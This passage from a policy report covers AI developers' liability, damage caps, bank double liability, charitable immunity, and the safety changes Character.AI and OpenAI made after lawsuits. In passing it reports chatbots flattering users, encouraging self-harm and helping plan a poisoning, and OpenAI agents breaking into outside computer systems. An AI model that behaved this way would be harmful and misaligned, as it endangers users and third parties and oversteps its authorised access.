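More recent data on oil wells are more relevant. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Among wells that had stopped producing, those that had been sold were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after the sale than those that hadn't. Wells bought by small companies were especially unlikely to be plugged. Some sales had an innocent purpose, since small companies with lower costs can keep a poor well going for longer.

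Limited liability protects the owner of a company that causes harm, but a developer that trained a dangerous model did some of the harm itself. It therefore couldn't escape liability just by selling access through a subsidiary. It would have to move the training into the subsidiary as well. The subsidiary could rent its chips from the parent and own very little that victims could take.

### Bank shareholders who owed double

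Until the 1930s, shareholders in many American banks had "double liability." If the bank failed, they lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' face value. The rules varied between states and between state and national banks, so economists could compare banks under different rules.

Esty (1998), in *The Impact of Contingent Liability on Commercial Bank Risk Taking*, found that banks under stricter liability rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add to them when losing money. The second result matters because a company with limited liability has the strongest reason to gamble when it is failing. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, found that double liability reduced risk in normal times but not when bank failures were widespread. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2019) compared similar state banks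 in neighbouring states during the Great Depression and found that the rate of distress was 29% higher among banks with ordinary limited liability than among those whose shareholders had extra liability.

Grossman's result and the Depression study differ on crises, but all three suggest that owners restrain a company when they have more of their own money at risk. Many of these banks were small and local, and their shareholders could monitor the managers. A comparable rule for AI would make an investor with $30 billion in a developer liable for another $30 billion if the developer couldn't pay its victims. That investor would surely ask more questions about safety, and might decide not to invest.

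### What share prices punish

Economists measure the damage to a company's reputation by comparing the market value it loses when news of wrongdoing breaks with the fines, damages and clean-up costs it later pays. If the company loses much more value than it pays, the difference is probably lost reputation.

*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) applied this method to listed companies that broke environmental rules between 1980 and 2000. The companies' market value fell by about the amount of their legal penalties, which suggests that investors expected hardly any loss of business.

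Companies that cheat their own customers suffer much larger reputational losses. In *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993), Karpoff and Lott found that legal costs and penalties explained less than a tenth of the firms' loss in value. Armour, Mayer and Polo studied British financial firms in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017). They found a reputational loss of nearly nine times the fine when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors, and none when it had harmed other people.

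These studies count against the idea that reputation can replace liability for harm to strangers. In the earlier example of extra safety testing, the developer stood to lose $30 billion of business after an accident. If customers don't punish harm to strangers, that figure should be much lower, and the row of the table where the developer loses no business is more realistic. In that row, a $1 billion cap reduced the value of testing from $250 million a year to $5 million.

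An AI catastrophe might be an exception. Most environmental violations get little publicity, but an AI system that shut down a country's hospitals would be widely reported. Customers might also take it as a warning about the product, whereas a paint factory's pollution is little evidence about the quality of its paint.

### Who owns the frontier developers

| Developer | Main owners | Could it pay $20bn in 2025, according to Trout? | Could it in late 2026? |
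|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, other investors and staff | Only if investors put in more money | Very likely, if investors stay |
| Anthropic | Founders, staff and investors including Amazon and Google | Perhaps not | Probably, if investors stay |
| Google | Alphabet, whose two founders hold just over half the votes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Public shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Yes | Yes |
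| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | Probably, with Musk's help | Yes, if SpaceX pays |

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its foundation held about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, and later fundraising has diluted both stakes. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Ordinary investors can buy shares in Google and Meta but can't outvote their founders. No shareholder could have overruled Musk, whom Friedman quotes saying that he had held back on AI and robots for years, then decided that they would arrive whether or not he took part.

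### Could they pay $20 billion?

Trout made his estimates in mid-2025, and the startups' finances have changed greatly since. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, so a $20 billion judgment would have equalled ten years' revenue. At the rate reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026), it would equal less than four months' revenue. Much of that revenue goes on computing, but a company growing that fast can usually raise money.

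Trout's figures put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion. By September 2026 the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. A $20 billion judgment would be about 1.4% of the later valuation. Alphabet could pay that judgment with little trouble. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (July 2026) reports that Alphabet planned $195 billion to $205 billion of capital spending for the year, and the judgment would be about a tenth of that.

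Investors aren't obliged to rescue a startup after a disaster, and will do so only if the surviving business is worth more than the damages it owes. If OpenAI lost 80% of a $1.4 trillion valuation, the remaining $280 billion would still justify paying $20 billion, but not $500 billion.

The surviving business could also shrink quickly. Trout notes that the startups' assets are mostly software, know-how and people, and that California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. He couldn't tell how much of OpenAI's funding was secured on its assets, and secured lenders collect before accident victims do. Trout counts Musk's personal fortune in xAI's favour, but victims can't reach it unless Musk chooses to spend it.

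So all five could probably pay a $20 billion judgment in late 2026, and none could pay for a disaster as costly as the coronavirus pandemic. For the largest disasters, Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one can't. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Rivals would then have a reason to watch each other, as the bank shareholders did. But those measures depend more on a developer's size than on how careful it is, so testing its models better wouldn't reduce its share much. Experiments on shared liability also suggest that each company might feel less responsible.

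### Investors' money and legal claims

Equity investors have, in effect, already paid for at least one large claim. In September 2025 Anthropic, which wasn't yet profitable, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, days after announcing that it had raised $13 billion from investors. In October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for legal claims, because insurers were reluctant to cover such large ones.

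The settlement shows that a startup with little profit isn't judgment-proof if investors believe in it. But this was an easy case, because the bill was less than 1% of the company's $183 billion valuation and the business was growing. Investors would have much more reason to withdraw after an accident big enough to make them doubt that the company had a future.

### Does a high valuation make a developer more careful?

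Banks with more to lose have tended to be more careful. Keeley (1990) argued in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* that American banks took more risk as competition eroded the value of their charters, because they had less to lose by failing. Akey and Appel's results fit this, since the effect they found was strongest in financially weak companies. By this logic, a developer worth $1 trillion should be more cautious than one worth $60 billion.

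But the source of a developer's value matters. Suppose two developers are each worth $1 trillion, and each has a 1% chance this year of a disaster that would destroy it. A month of extra testing would halve that chance, which is worth $5 billion to each. One earns steady profits and would lose $1 billion from the delay, so it tests. The other earns nothing yet, and its value comes entirely from a 20% chance of winning a $5 trillion prize. If the delay lowers that chance to 19%, its expected loss is $50 billion, so it doesn't test.

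Doubling the prize would not make testing worthwhile. The second developer would be worth $2 trillion and testing would be worth $10 billion, but the delay would cost $100 billion. When a valuation depends on winning a race, a higher valuation raises the cost and the benefit of caution in the same proportion.

Real developers are somewhere in between. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, implies that the $1.4 trillion valuation is about 20 times OpenAI's annual recurring revenue. OpenAI therefore has a real business to protect, but most of its valuation still depends on growth that hasn't happened. Alphabet and Meta have large advertising profits that an AI disaster might put at risk, so they ought to be more cautious, though each also fears that a rival's AI could take that business away.

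For developers this valuable, a $20 billion judgment is too small to matter much. Halving a 1% annual chance of one is worth $100 million a year, while billions are at stake in the race. Damages of $500 billion would matter more if the business survived to pay them, because halving the same chance would be worth $2.5 billion a year. A $20 billion cap on damages would reduce that to $100 million.

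As developers grow richer, they therefore have more to lose from liability for a disaster and more to gain from a cap on it. A $500 billion cap would not have reduced OpenAI shareholders' losses in March 2025, when the company was worth $300 billion. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, the same cap could save them hundreds of billions of dollars after the worst disasters.

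## Nonprofit and mission-driven organisations under tort exposure

Some organisations have no shareholders, and others say they put a mission ahead of their shareholders' interests. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic's charter commits it to a public benefit. One prediction is that such organisations don't need liability, because they already want to protect people, as a hospital or a church does. The opposite prediction is that they respond to liability more strongly than businesses do, because any damages they pay reduce the money available for their mission.

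The economic model can represent the first prediction by assuming the organisation cares somewhat about its victims. In the earlier example, extra testing saved strangers an average of $250 million a year. An organisation that gives strangers' losses half the weight of its own would value that saving at $125 million a year even if nobody could sue it. Full liability would add $250 million a year to its incentive to test, and a $1 billion cap would cut that addition to $5 million. The cap removes as much incentive as it would for a selfish company, but more remains. An organisation that gave strangers' losses the same weight as its own would take every precaution worth its cost even without liability, so a cap would do no harm.

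The second prediction is weaker than it sounds. Suppose a charity believes that each dollar it spends on its programmes does two dollars' worth of good. Paying $1 million in damages then means giving up $2 million of good, and so does spending $1 million on safety. Its reasons to avoid damages and to avoid paying for precautions both double, so it makes the same choice as a business. It would be more careful only if damages harmed it in a way that safety spending doesn't, for instance by closing it or driving away its donors.

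### When nobody could sue a charity

For much of the twentieth century, an injured patient couldn't sue most American charitable hospitals for negligence. Massachusetts adopted this rule, called charitable immunity, in 1876, and by 1938 the high courts of 40 states had accepted it, according to Canon and Jaros's *The Impact of Changes in Judicial Doctrine*. According to USLAW's *The Charitable Immunity Doctrine in the United States*, judges reasoned that damages would divert donations from the purpose the donors intended, that society needed charities to survive, and that people who accepted free help had implicitly accepted the risk.

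Courts began to abandon charitable immunity after 1942, when Judge Wiley Rutledge wrote that he had seen no evidence of liability ruining charities in the states that allowed it. By 1975, 35 states had abolished or rejected the rule, and only seven still had it in full. Many of the judges noted that hospitals had become large organisations with salaried staff and could now buy insurance.

Researchers who studied the abolition of charitable immunity measured hospital room prices, so their results don't show whether charitable hospitals hurt fewer patients once patients could sue. Canon and Jaros compared states that had just abolished immunity with states whose rule hadn't changed. In 13 of the 14 years they could compare, prices rose faster over the next two years in the states that had abolished it. *Changing the Common Law* (Caldeira, 1981) followed 24 states separately and accounted for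 the arrival of Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes. Abolition was followed by a lasting price rise in 13 states and a brief one in three, and had no effect in eight.

Higher prices could reflect spending on insurance, safety or both. Canon and Jaros report that lawsuits against hospitals rose sharply and that hospitals eagerly bought insurance, so insurance probably explains much of the increase in prices. Some hospitals in Maine bought it while they were still immune, which suggests they expected the law to change. Even a study of injuries might therefore have found little difference between states.

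A few states still limit the damages charities owe. Altman LLP, a law firm that represents injured patients, describes a Massachusetts case in which a judge cut a $20 million verdict against a nonprofit hospital because of the state's cap. Patients there can still sue the doctors and nurses, so the cap reduces the threat of liability less than its size suggests.

Comparisons of nonprofit and for-profit hospitals don't settle the question either. In 2002, P. J. Devereaux and colleagues pooled studies of about 26,000 American hospitals and found that deaths were about 2% more common in the for-profit ones. This mildly supports the idea that nonprofits take more care, though the difference could come from staffing or from the patients each kind attracts. The comparison also doesn't measure how either kind responds to lawsuits. A proper test would measure whether a change in malpractice law affected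 for-profit hospitals more than nonprofit ones, but most malpractice research compares states without separating the two.

### Volunteers who feared lawsuits

Between 1984 and 1997, 29 states and the District of Columbia protected volunteers in general from suits over ordinary negligence, and a federal law extended similar protection to the rest of the country in 1997. Using surveys of about 19,000 people, Horwitz and Mead (2009) found in *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished* that 57% of people volunteered where volunteers had immunity, compared with 48% elsewhere. The gap was still eight or nine percentage points after they adjusted for income, education and other characteristics.

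The adjusted gap almost vanished when Horwitz and Mead also allowed for differences between survey years. They argue that this adjustment hides the laws' real effect because so many of them came in at about the same time. They may be right, but the data can't distinguish an effect of the laws from a general rise in volunteering. The federal law also had no measurable effect of its own in the states that had lacked immunity.

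The volunteers faced little risk of being sued in any case. Horwitz and Mead found only seven straightforward negligence claims against volunteers in written court decisions from 1978 to 2006. In a 1988 Gallup survey, 16% of nonprofit directors said they had withheld their services for fear of liability, though only 2% had ever faced a suit. If those answers are honest, some people who work for a cause overreact to a tiny risk of a lawsuit, whereas Ball thinks company managers ignore such risks. One reason for the difference might be that volunteers' own savings are at stake.

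The study measures how much people do but not how carefully they do it. It suggests that liability might lead mission-driven people to do less, which at a frontier developer could mean that the most cautious staff leave first.

### What charities' safety staff reported

In the early 1990s, the director of the Non-Profit Risk Management Center, which advises charities, told an interviewer that he had started the job doubting that lawsuits had much effect. He changed his mind after seeing preschools and mentoring organisations screen and supervise adults more carefully because they feared suits over sexual abuse. Charities were also choosing and training their van drivers better. He wasn't a neutral witness, since his organisation exists because charities worry about liability.

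Risk managers at public agencies in California also said they wanted to prevent accidents regardless of liability, but that the prospect of damages helped them persuade others in the organisation to pay for prevention. The risk office at UCLA's Medical Center, which largely insured itself, looked for lessons in the center's errors. It traced one wrong prescription to a typing error in a chemotherapy protocol, and another to two similarly named drugs in similar bottles.

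A verdict also seems to have prompted California's transport department, a public agency with no profit to protect, to make a road safer. The city of Santa Monica and local property owners had urged the department for years to separate the lanes on a dangerous stretch of the Pacific Coast Highway. In 1983 a jury awarded $2.1 million to the widow of a driver who had died in a head-on crash there, and within days the department announced that it would build a barrier. It may already have been planning one, but it had not announced it before the verdict.

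These accounts are evidence against the first prediction. People inside mission-driven organisations cared about safety and still found liability useful, because their colleagues wanted to spend the money on other things. But the accounts mostly concern accidents that had already happened nearby.

### Child abuse in churches and youth groups

Churches and youth organisations had an undisputed duty to protect children, but it often wasn't enough to make them do so. For decades, Catholic bishops moved priests accused of abuse to new parishes. The Boy Scouts of America kept confidential files on suspected abusers and didn't always report them to the police.

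Lawsuits against Catholic dioceses became a serious expense in the mid-1980s, and insurers responded by excluding sexual abuse from many policies. The bishops agreed on voluntary principles in 1992. They did not adopt binding national rules until June 2002, five months after the Boston Globe began reporting on how the Boston archdiocese had protected abusers. The rules required dioceses to remove abusive priests from ministry, check the backgrounds of staff and volunteers, and accept audits.

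So publicity brought changes within months that years of claims had not. But the Globe relied heavily on church documents that plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained in lawsuits and that a judge unsealed at the newspaper's request, so without the suits it would have had much less to publish. Insurance also played a part. In the late 1990s, an insurer owned by Catholic dioceses had created VIRTUS, a training programme on preventing abuse, which many dioceses used to meet the 2002 rules.

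It is harder to say how much abuse any of this prevented. A John Jay College study commissioned by the bishops found that abuse by priests had peaked around 1980 and fallen sharply before the national rules existed. Early lawsuits may have contributed to the fall, but so may better training of priests and growing public awareness of child abuse.

Like BP, the Boston archdiocese paid far more than its liability cap. Massachusetts law then limited a charity's liability to $20,000 per claim. Victims got around this by suing bishops personally, and in 2003 the archdiocese settled with more than 500 people for about $85 million. The cap doesn't explain why bishops moved abusive priests, because the Los Angeles archdiocese, which paid $660 million in 2007, did the same even though California had abolished charitable immunity in 1951.

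The Boy Scouts' clearest response to a lawsuit came in 2010. That April an Oregon jury ordered the organisation to pay $18.5 million in punitive damages, and from June it required every registered adult volunteer to take child protection training. It had introduced a rule in the 1980s that at least two adults must supervise outings, and had been extending background checks since 2003, so the verdict may have hastened a change that was coming anyway.

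In 2020 the Boy Scouts filed for bankruptcy after several states allowed people to sue over abuse from decades earlier. About 82,000 people filed claims, and the settlement was worth about $2.46 billion. Survivors also used the negotiations to obtain further safety changes. But the people who ignored the abuse in the 1970s couldn't have known that legislatures would later reopen expired claims. A law that makes AI developers pay for past harm would likewise compensate victims without having deterred anyone, though it might make other developers expect the same treatment.

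Some dioceses tried to shield their money from legal claims. In 2007 the archbishop of Milwaukee asked the Vatican for permission to move nearly $57 million into a trust for cemeteries, writing that this would better protect the funds from such claims. The archdiocese said the money had always been meant for the upkeep of the graves. An organisation that believes in its mission can feel justified in keeping money from the people it has harmed, because it thinks there are better uses for it.

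### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and the nonprofit's board kept control after the company began taking investors' money. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pushed for his return, and he returned within days. This is the best-known case of a body meant to protect an AI company's mission using its strongest power. The board didn't present the dismissal as a dispute over a particular safety decision.

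The episode led OpenAI to seek a new structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed a separate nonprofit that would do philanthropy, with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to the campaign group Not for Private Gain's *November update*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, could have sued to stop it. In October 2025, after more than a year of review, the Delaware Department of Justice announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* that the state wouldn't object to a revised plan.

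OpenAI accepted several conditions.

- The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints and removes the directors of the business, which is now a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter). Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* adds that the business must put safety and security above shareholders' interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release.
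- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors must not sit on the board of the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).
- The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before anyone restricts its powers, and both it and the business must report to them regularly. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that the two states kept the right to go to court.

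Unlike liability, these conditions let an attorney general act before anyone is hurt and without tracing a harm to a model. But they depend on a few officials noticing a problem, and outsiders see little of what the committee does. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

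The Foundation also has money at stake. At the 26% share it held in October 2025, a $20 billion judgment against OpenAI would cost it about $5 billion that it could otherwise give away to further its mission. But its stake also gains value when OpenAI gets ahead of its rivals, so the Foundation has financial reasons both to fear lawsuits and to prefer speed.

### Has the committee changed a decision?

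In September 2024, OpenAI gave the committee power to delay releases, removed Altman from it and made Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, its chair, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. OpenAI's clearest decision to withhold a model came two years later, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* gives an explanation from the company's head of safety systems. Neither report mentions the Foundation or its committee.

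The committee might have pressed for the delay in private, or the staff might have delayed because they expected a veto. But nothing on the public record shows that the committee has ever stopped a release, and it had allowed the release of the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the Foundation's board and the committee that month. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. According to the same report, Kolter had not commented publicly on that year's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside computer systems. Christiano's appointment makes a veto more likely, but he had been on the committee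 for less than three weeks before the GPT-6.1 announcement, so his presence is weak evidence about why OpenAI made that decision.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This protects directors who choose caution over profit but doesn't require that choice. Only shareholders with a substantial stake can sue to enforce the duty, so the victims of a disaster would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

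Anthropic also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. That number is designed to grow to a majority. The trust first chose a director in 2024. A large enough majority of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent. Like OpenAI's committee, the trust is not publicly known to have overruled management on a safety decision, and in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause even with the trust in place.

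The mission does seem to have affected one early decision. In 2022 Anthropic held back a version of its chatbot, Claude, and later said that it had wanted to avoid setting off a race. The race started anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic's founders may not have concluded that waiting works. They made the choice without pressure from a trust, when the company had few customers to disappoint.

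### When the mission is a reason to hurry

OpenAI's founders worried that Google would control advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought they could develop it more safely. Anthropic has argued that powerful AI is probably coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than leave it to others. On this view, a developer that delays may put the world in more danger, because a less careful company will take the lead.

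A calculation with invented risks shows when the argument works. Suppose three evenly matched developers are racing, and one believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if it wins and a 20% chance if a rival does. As in Gan's model, a month's delay lowers its chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. The delay makes the world safer only if the extra month brings its own risk below about 9.5%. If the developer thinks its rivals' risk is 30%, the month must bring its own risk below about 9%. If it thinks its rivals are no more dangerous than it is, any reduction in its own risk justifies the delay.

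The case for hurrying therefore depends on how much safer the developer thinks it is than its rivals, and people tend to think well of their own organisations. If all three developers believe they are the most careful, all three will hurry, though at most one can be right. An outside body such as a trust may not correct this, because its members may share the belief.

Liability gives a mission-driven company a reason to delay releasing a model, whatever it thinks of its competitors, because it pays only for the harm its own model does. A liability cap low enough to reduce what the company expects to pay weakens that reason, so the decision depends more on the company's confidence in itself.

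## What AI companies changed after being sued

Families began suing AI companies over harm to chatbot users in October 2024, and the companies have changed their products many times since. Character.AI, which runs a site where people chat with invented characters, and OpenAI both have long public records, but only OpenAI is a frontier developer. A lawsuit doesn't necessarily cause the changes that follow it, because a suit over a child's death also attracts reporters, legislators and regulators. The cause matters when considering liability caps, because a company that mainly fears bad publicity would behave the same way if the law limited what it had to pay.

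### Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In that case, Judge Conway declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

| Date | Lawsuits and official action | What Character.AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Pop-ups that direct users who mention self-harm to a suicide hotline |
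| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | A more restricted model for users under 18 |
| March 2025 | – | Weekly activity reports for parents |
| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets Garcia's case go forward | – |
| September 2025 | More families sue; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) questions seven companies about companion chatbots | – |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | Announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s, from 25 November |
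| January 2026 | Garcia's suit and four others settle; Kentucky sues | – |
| May 2026 | Pennsylvania sues over a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist | – |
| October 2026 | Character.AI files for bankruptcy; 40 attorneys general ask for safety terms in any sale | – |
| December 2026 | – | Agrees to sell the platform without under-18 users' accounts |

Character.AI announced the pop-ups within about a day of Garcia's suit. Designing and testing such a feature takes longer than a day, so the work must have started earlier, perhaps because the company already knew about Setzer's death or expected a suit.

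The early changes may not have achieved much. Kentucky's attorney general cites chats from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or cut themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. It isn't clear how those chats came about, and Kentucky hasn't proved its case.

Character.AI took a much bigger step when it ended open-ended chat for minors, because it stopped offering its main product to a whole group of users. The company said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so the loss of business may have been modest. Several things other than the lawsuits could also have caused the change.

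- The FTC had opened its inquiry seven weeks earlier, and several states were also investigating the company.
- California's governor had signed the companion chatbot law 16 days earlier. It requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. It doesn't ban open-ended chat with minors, and the governor vetoed a stricter bill the same day, so Character.AI went further than the law required. The law also lets injured users sue, which makes it partly a form of liability.
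- Reporters had covered the deaths heavily, and parents had testified to the Senate.
- Utah and Texas had passed laws making app stores check users' ages. Those laws could have forced Character.AI to learn which users were children, but not to stop offering them its chatbots.
- The company had been building separate products for teenagers since 2024.

In its announcement, Character.AI mentioned news reports and regulators but didn't credit the lawsuits. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* quotes the company acknowledging "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology. Its failure to credit the lawsuits is weak evidence that they didn't influence its decision, since a company defending a wrongful death case has little to gain by saying that the case changed its mind. The ban itself didn't hurt its defence,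 because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that a company was at fault.

Some of the rival causes were also effects of the lawsuits, so the lawsuits probably did more than a list of separate causes suggests. The states began investigating after Garcia sued, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* reports that the suits also spurred scrutiny from California's lawmakers. But much of the lawsuits' effect came from the attention they attracted, as with the church documents in Boston, and a damages cap of several billion dollars wouldn't have reduced that attention.

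Character.AI banned open-ended chat for children before the January settlements, so the settlements didn't cause the ban. The prospect of paying could have caused it, because every month of these chats created possible new claimants. The companies didn't disclose what they paid, and nobody had to testify at a trial about why Character.AI made the change.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). High computing costs also contributed. Computing cost the company $10 million a month in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to figures from its chief executive relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Koebler points out in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics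 of AI Don't Work* (2026) that larger AI companies have similar costs but can raise new money or draw on advertising profits.

The judgment-proof model predicts that a company running out of money will be careless, but Character.AI restricted its product for minors while in that position. One possible reason is that it might need a buyer, and new claims from children would have put buyers off. Giving up some users could also have been easier because most users brought in less money than they cost.

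The people Character.AI allegedly harmed may not collect much. The company will get $44.7 million from two sales if the court approves them. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that a new company backed by a venture fund will buy the app, and that Disney will pay another $20 million for a technology licence. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney had hired 66 of Character.AI's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180 million over three years. That is about four times what the two sales would bring in. Trout warned that an AI startup's most valuable assets are its people, and most of Character.AI's staff left before most claimants could collect anything. The judge let the sale process go ahead but didn't approve the legal releases Disney and the former employees had negotiated, so claims over the hiring remain possible.

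The states had some influence over the sale. In an October filing, they warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors. By December Character.AI had agreed that under-18 users' accounts and data wouldn't go to the buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it also promised that the buyer would keep its safety standards, but didn't mention the ban on open-ended chat. On 3 December attorneys general still asked the judge to delay the sale hearing by a week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

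### OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam. OpenAI had begun changing ChatGPT before then.

| Date | Lawsuits and official action | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | Withdraws an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users |
| 4 August 2025 | – | Adds reminders to take a break |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Admits that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and promises parental controls |
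| September 2025 | The FTC questions OpenAI | Launches parental controls |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits | Publishes a "Teen Safety Blueprint" |
| December 2025 | – | Adds rules for under-18s to its public rulebook for models |
| January 2026 | – | Starts estimating users' ages |
| February 2026 | – | Withdraws GPT-4o, the model in many of the suits, from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues | – |
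| August 2026 | Meta settles with nearly every state over social media | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| September 2026 | British Columbia sues | – |
| 13–14 October 2026 | Eight states and five sets of private plaintiffs sue | – |

Parental controls are the change whose timing best matches the lawsuit. OpenAI promised them on the day the Raines sued and launched them about a month later. Large companies rarely build a product feature from scratch that quickly, so the suit probably sped up work already under way. The Raines' story was also on front pages that week, so we can't tell from the timing how much OpenAI was responding to the threat of damages and how much to bad publicity.

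No lawsuit prompted the April and early August changes. Users complained loudly about the flattering update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, many users protested, and it soon brought the model back for paying customers. GPT-4o then stayed in ChatGPT for almost six months after the Raines sued. OpenAI withdrew it the day after Bowen Wan, the epilepsy patient who had been using it, died. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day, so OpenAI gave up little by taking this precaution.

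ChatGPT for Teens went further than parental controls. OpenAI automatically gives this version to anyone it estimates is under 18. The version blocks romantic chat and can't suggest that it has feelings for the user. Parental controls work only if both the teenager and the parent sign up, but the new protections don't depend on the parent, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT For Teens' With Stronger Safeguards* (2026).

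By then OpenAI had several reasons to act. Dozens of families and then Florida had sued it, and Meta agreed that same month to an $18 billion settlement with the states. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, as Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT for Teens with stronger guardrails, parental controls* (2026) reports. Companies that do so must describe their legal risks to investors, which makes lawsuits harder to ignore. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* presented the launch as the next step after parental controls, the new rules for under-18s and age estimation, so the work was at least partly under way before Florida sued.

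People disagree about how much safer these changes made ChatGPT. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, killed himself in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. His parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age and didn't alert them when he asked about ending his life 23 days before his death, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some protections in the teen version didn't work as intended.

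### The October 2026 complaints

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share the same lawyers and much of the same text. The states mainly claim that OpenAI told people ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits the same day, including the Habibs' and one by a man who says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. The thirteenth complaint, filed a day earlier, is a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of collecting children's data without their parents' consent.

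A state that sues over misleading safety claims generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, which is the biggest obstacle for families. Some of the states' other claims, such as public nuisance, may still require proof of causation. The states want penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT treats young users. Those orders would bind OpenAI, unlike its voluntary changes.

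Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all of the states' examples may date from before ChatGPT for Teens, so OpenAI might have avoided some of the states' claims by acting a year earlier. If other developers learned that lesson, it would count in favour of deterrence. OpenAI responded by defending its existing protections and asking the states for industry-wide policies. Meta had also urged its competitors to match the safety measures in its settlement. A company that has to restrict its product would prefer its rivals to do the same, for much the same reason that Gan's labs would rather slow down together.

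A lawyer who supports the class action argues that having to pay for children's data would give OpenAI an incentive to make a safer product, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI звинуватили у використанні "страхів, надій та секретів" дітей для навчання ШІ*. Nobody can test this deterrence premise on these suits until OpenAI has had time to react.

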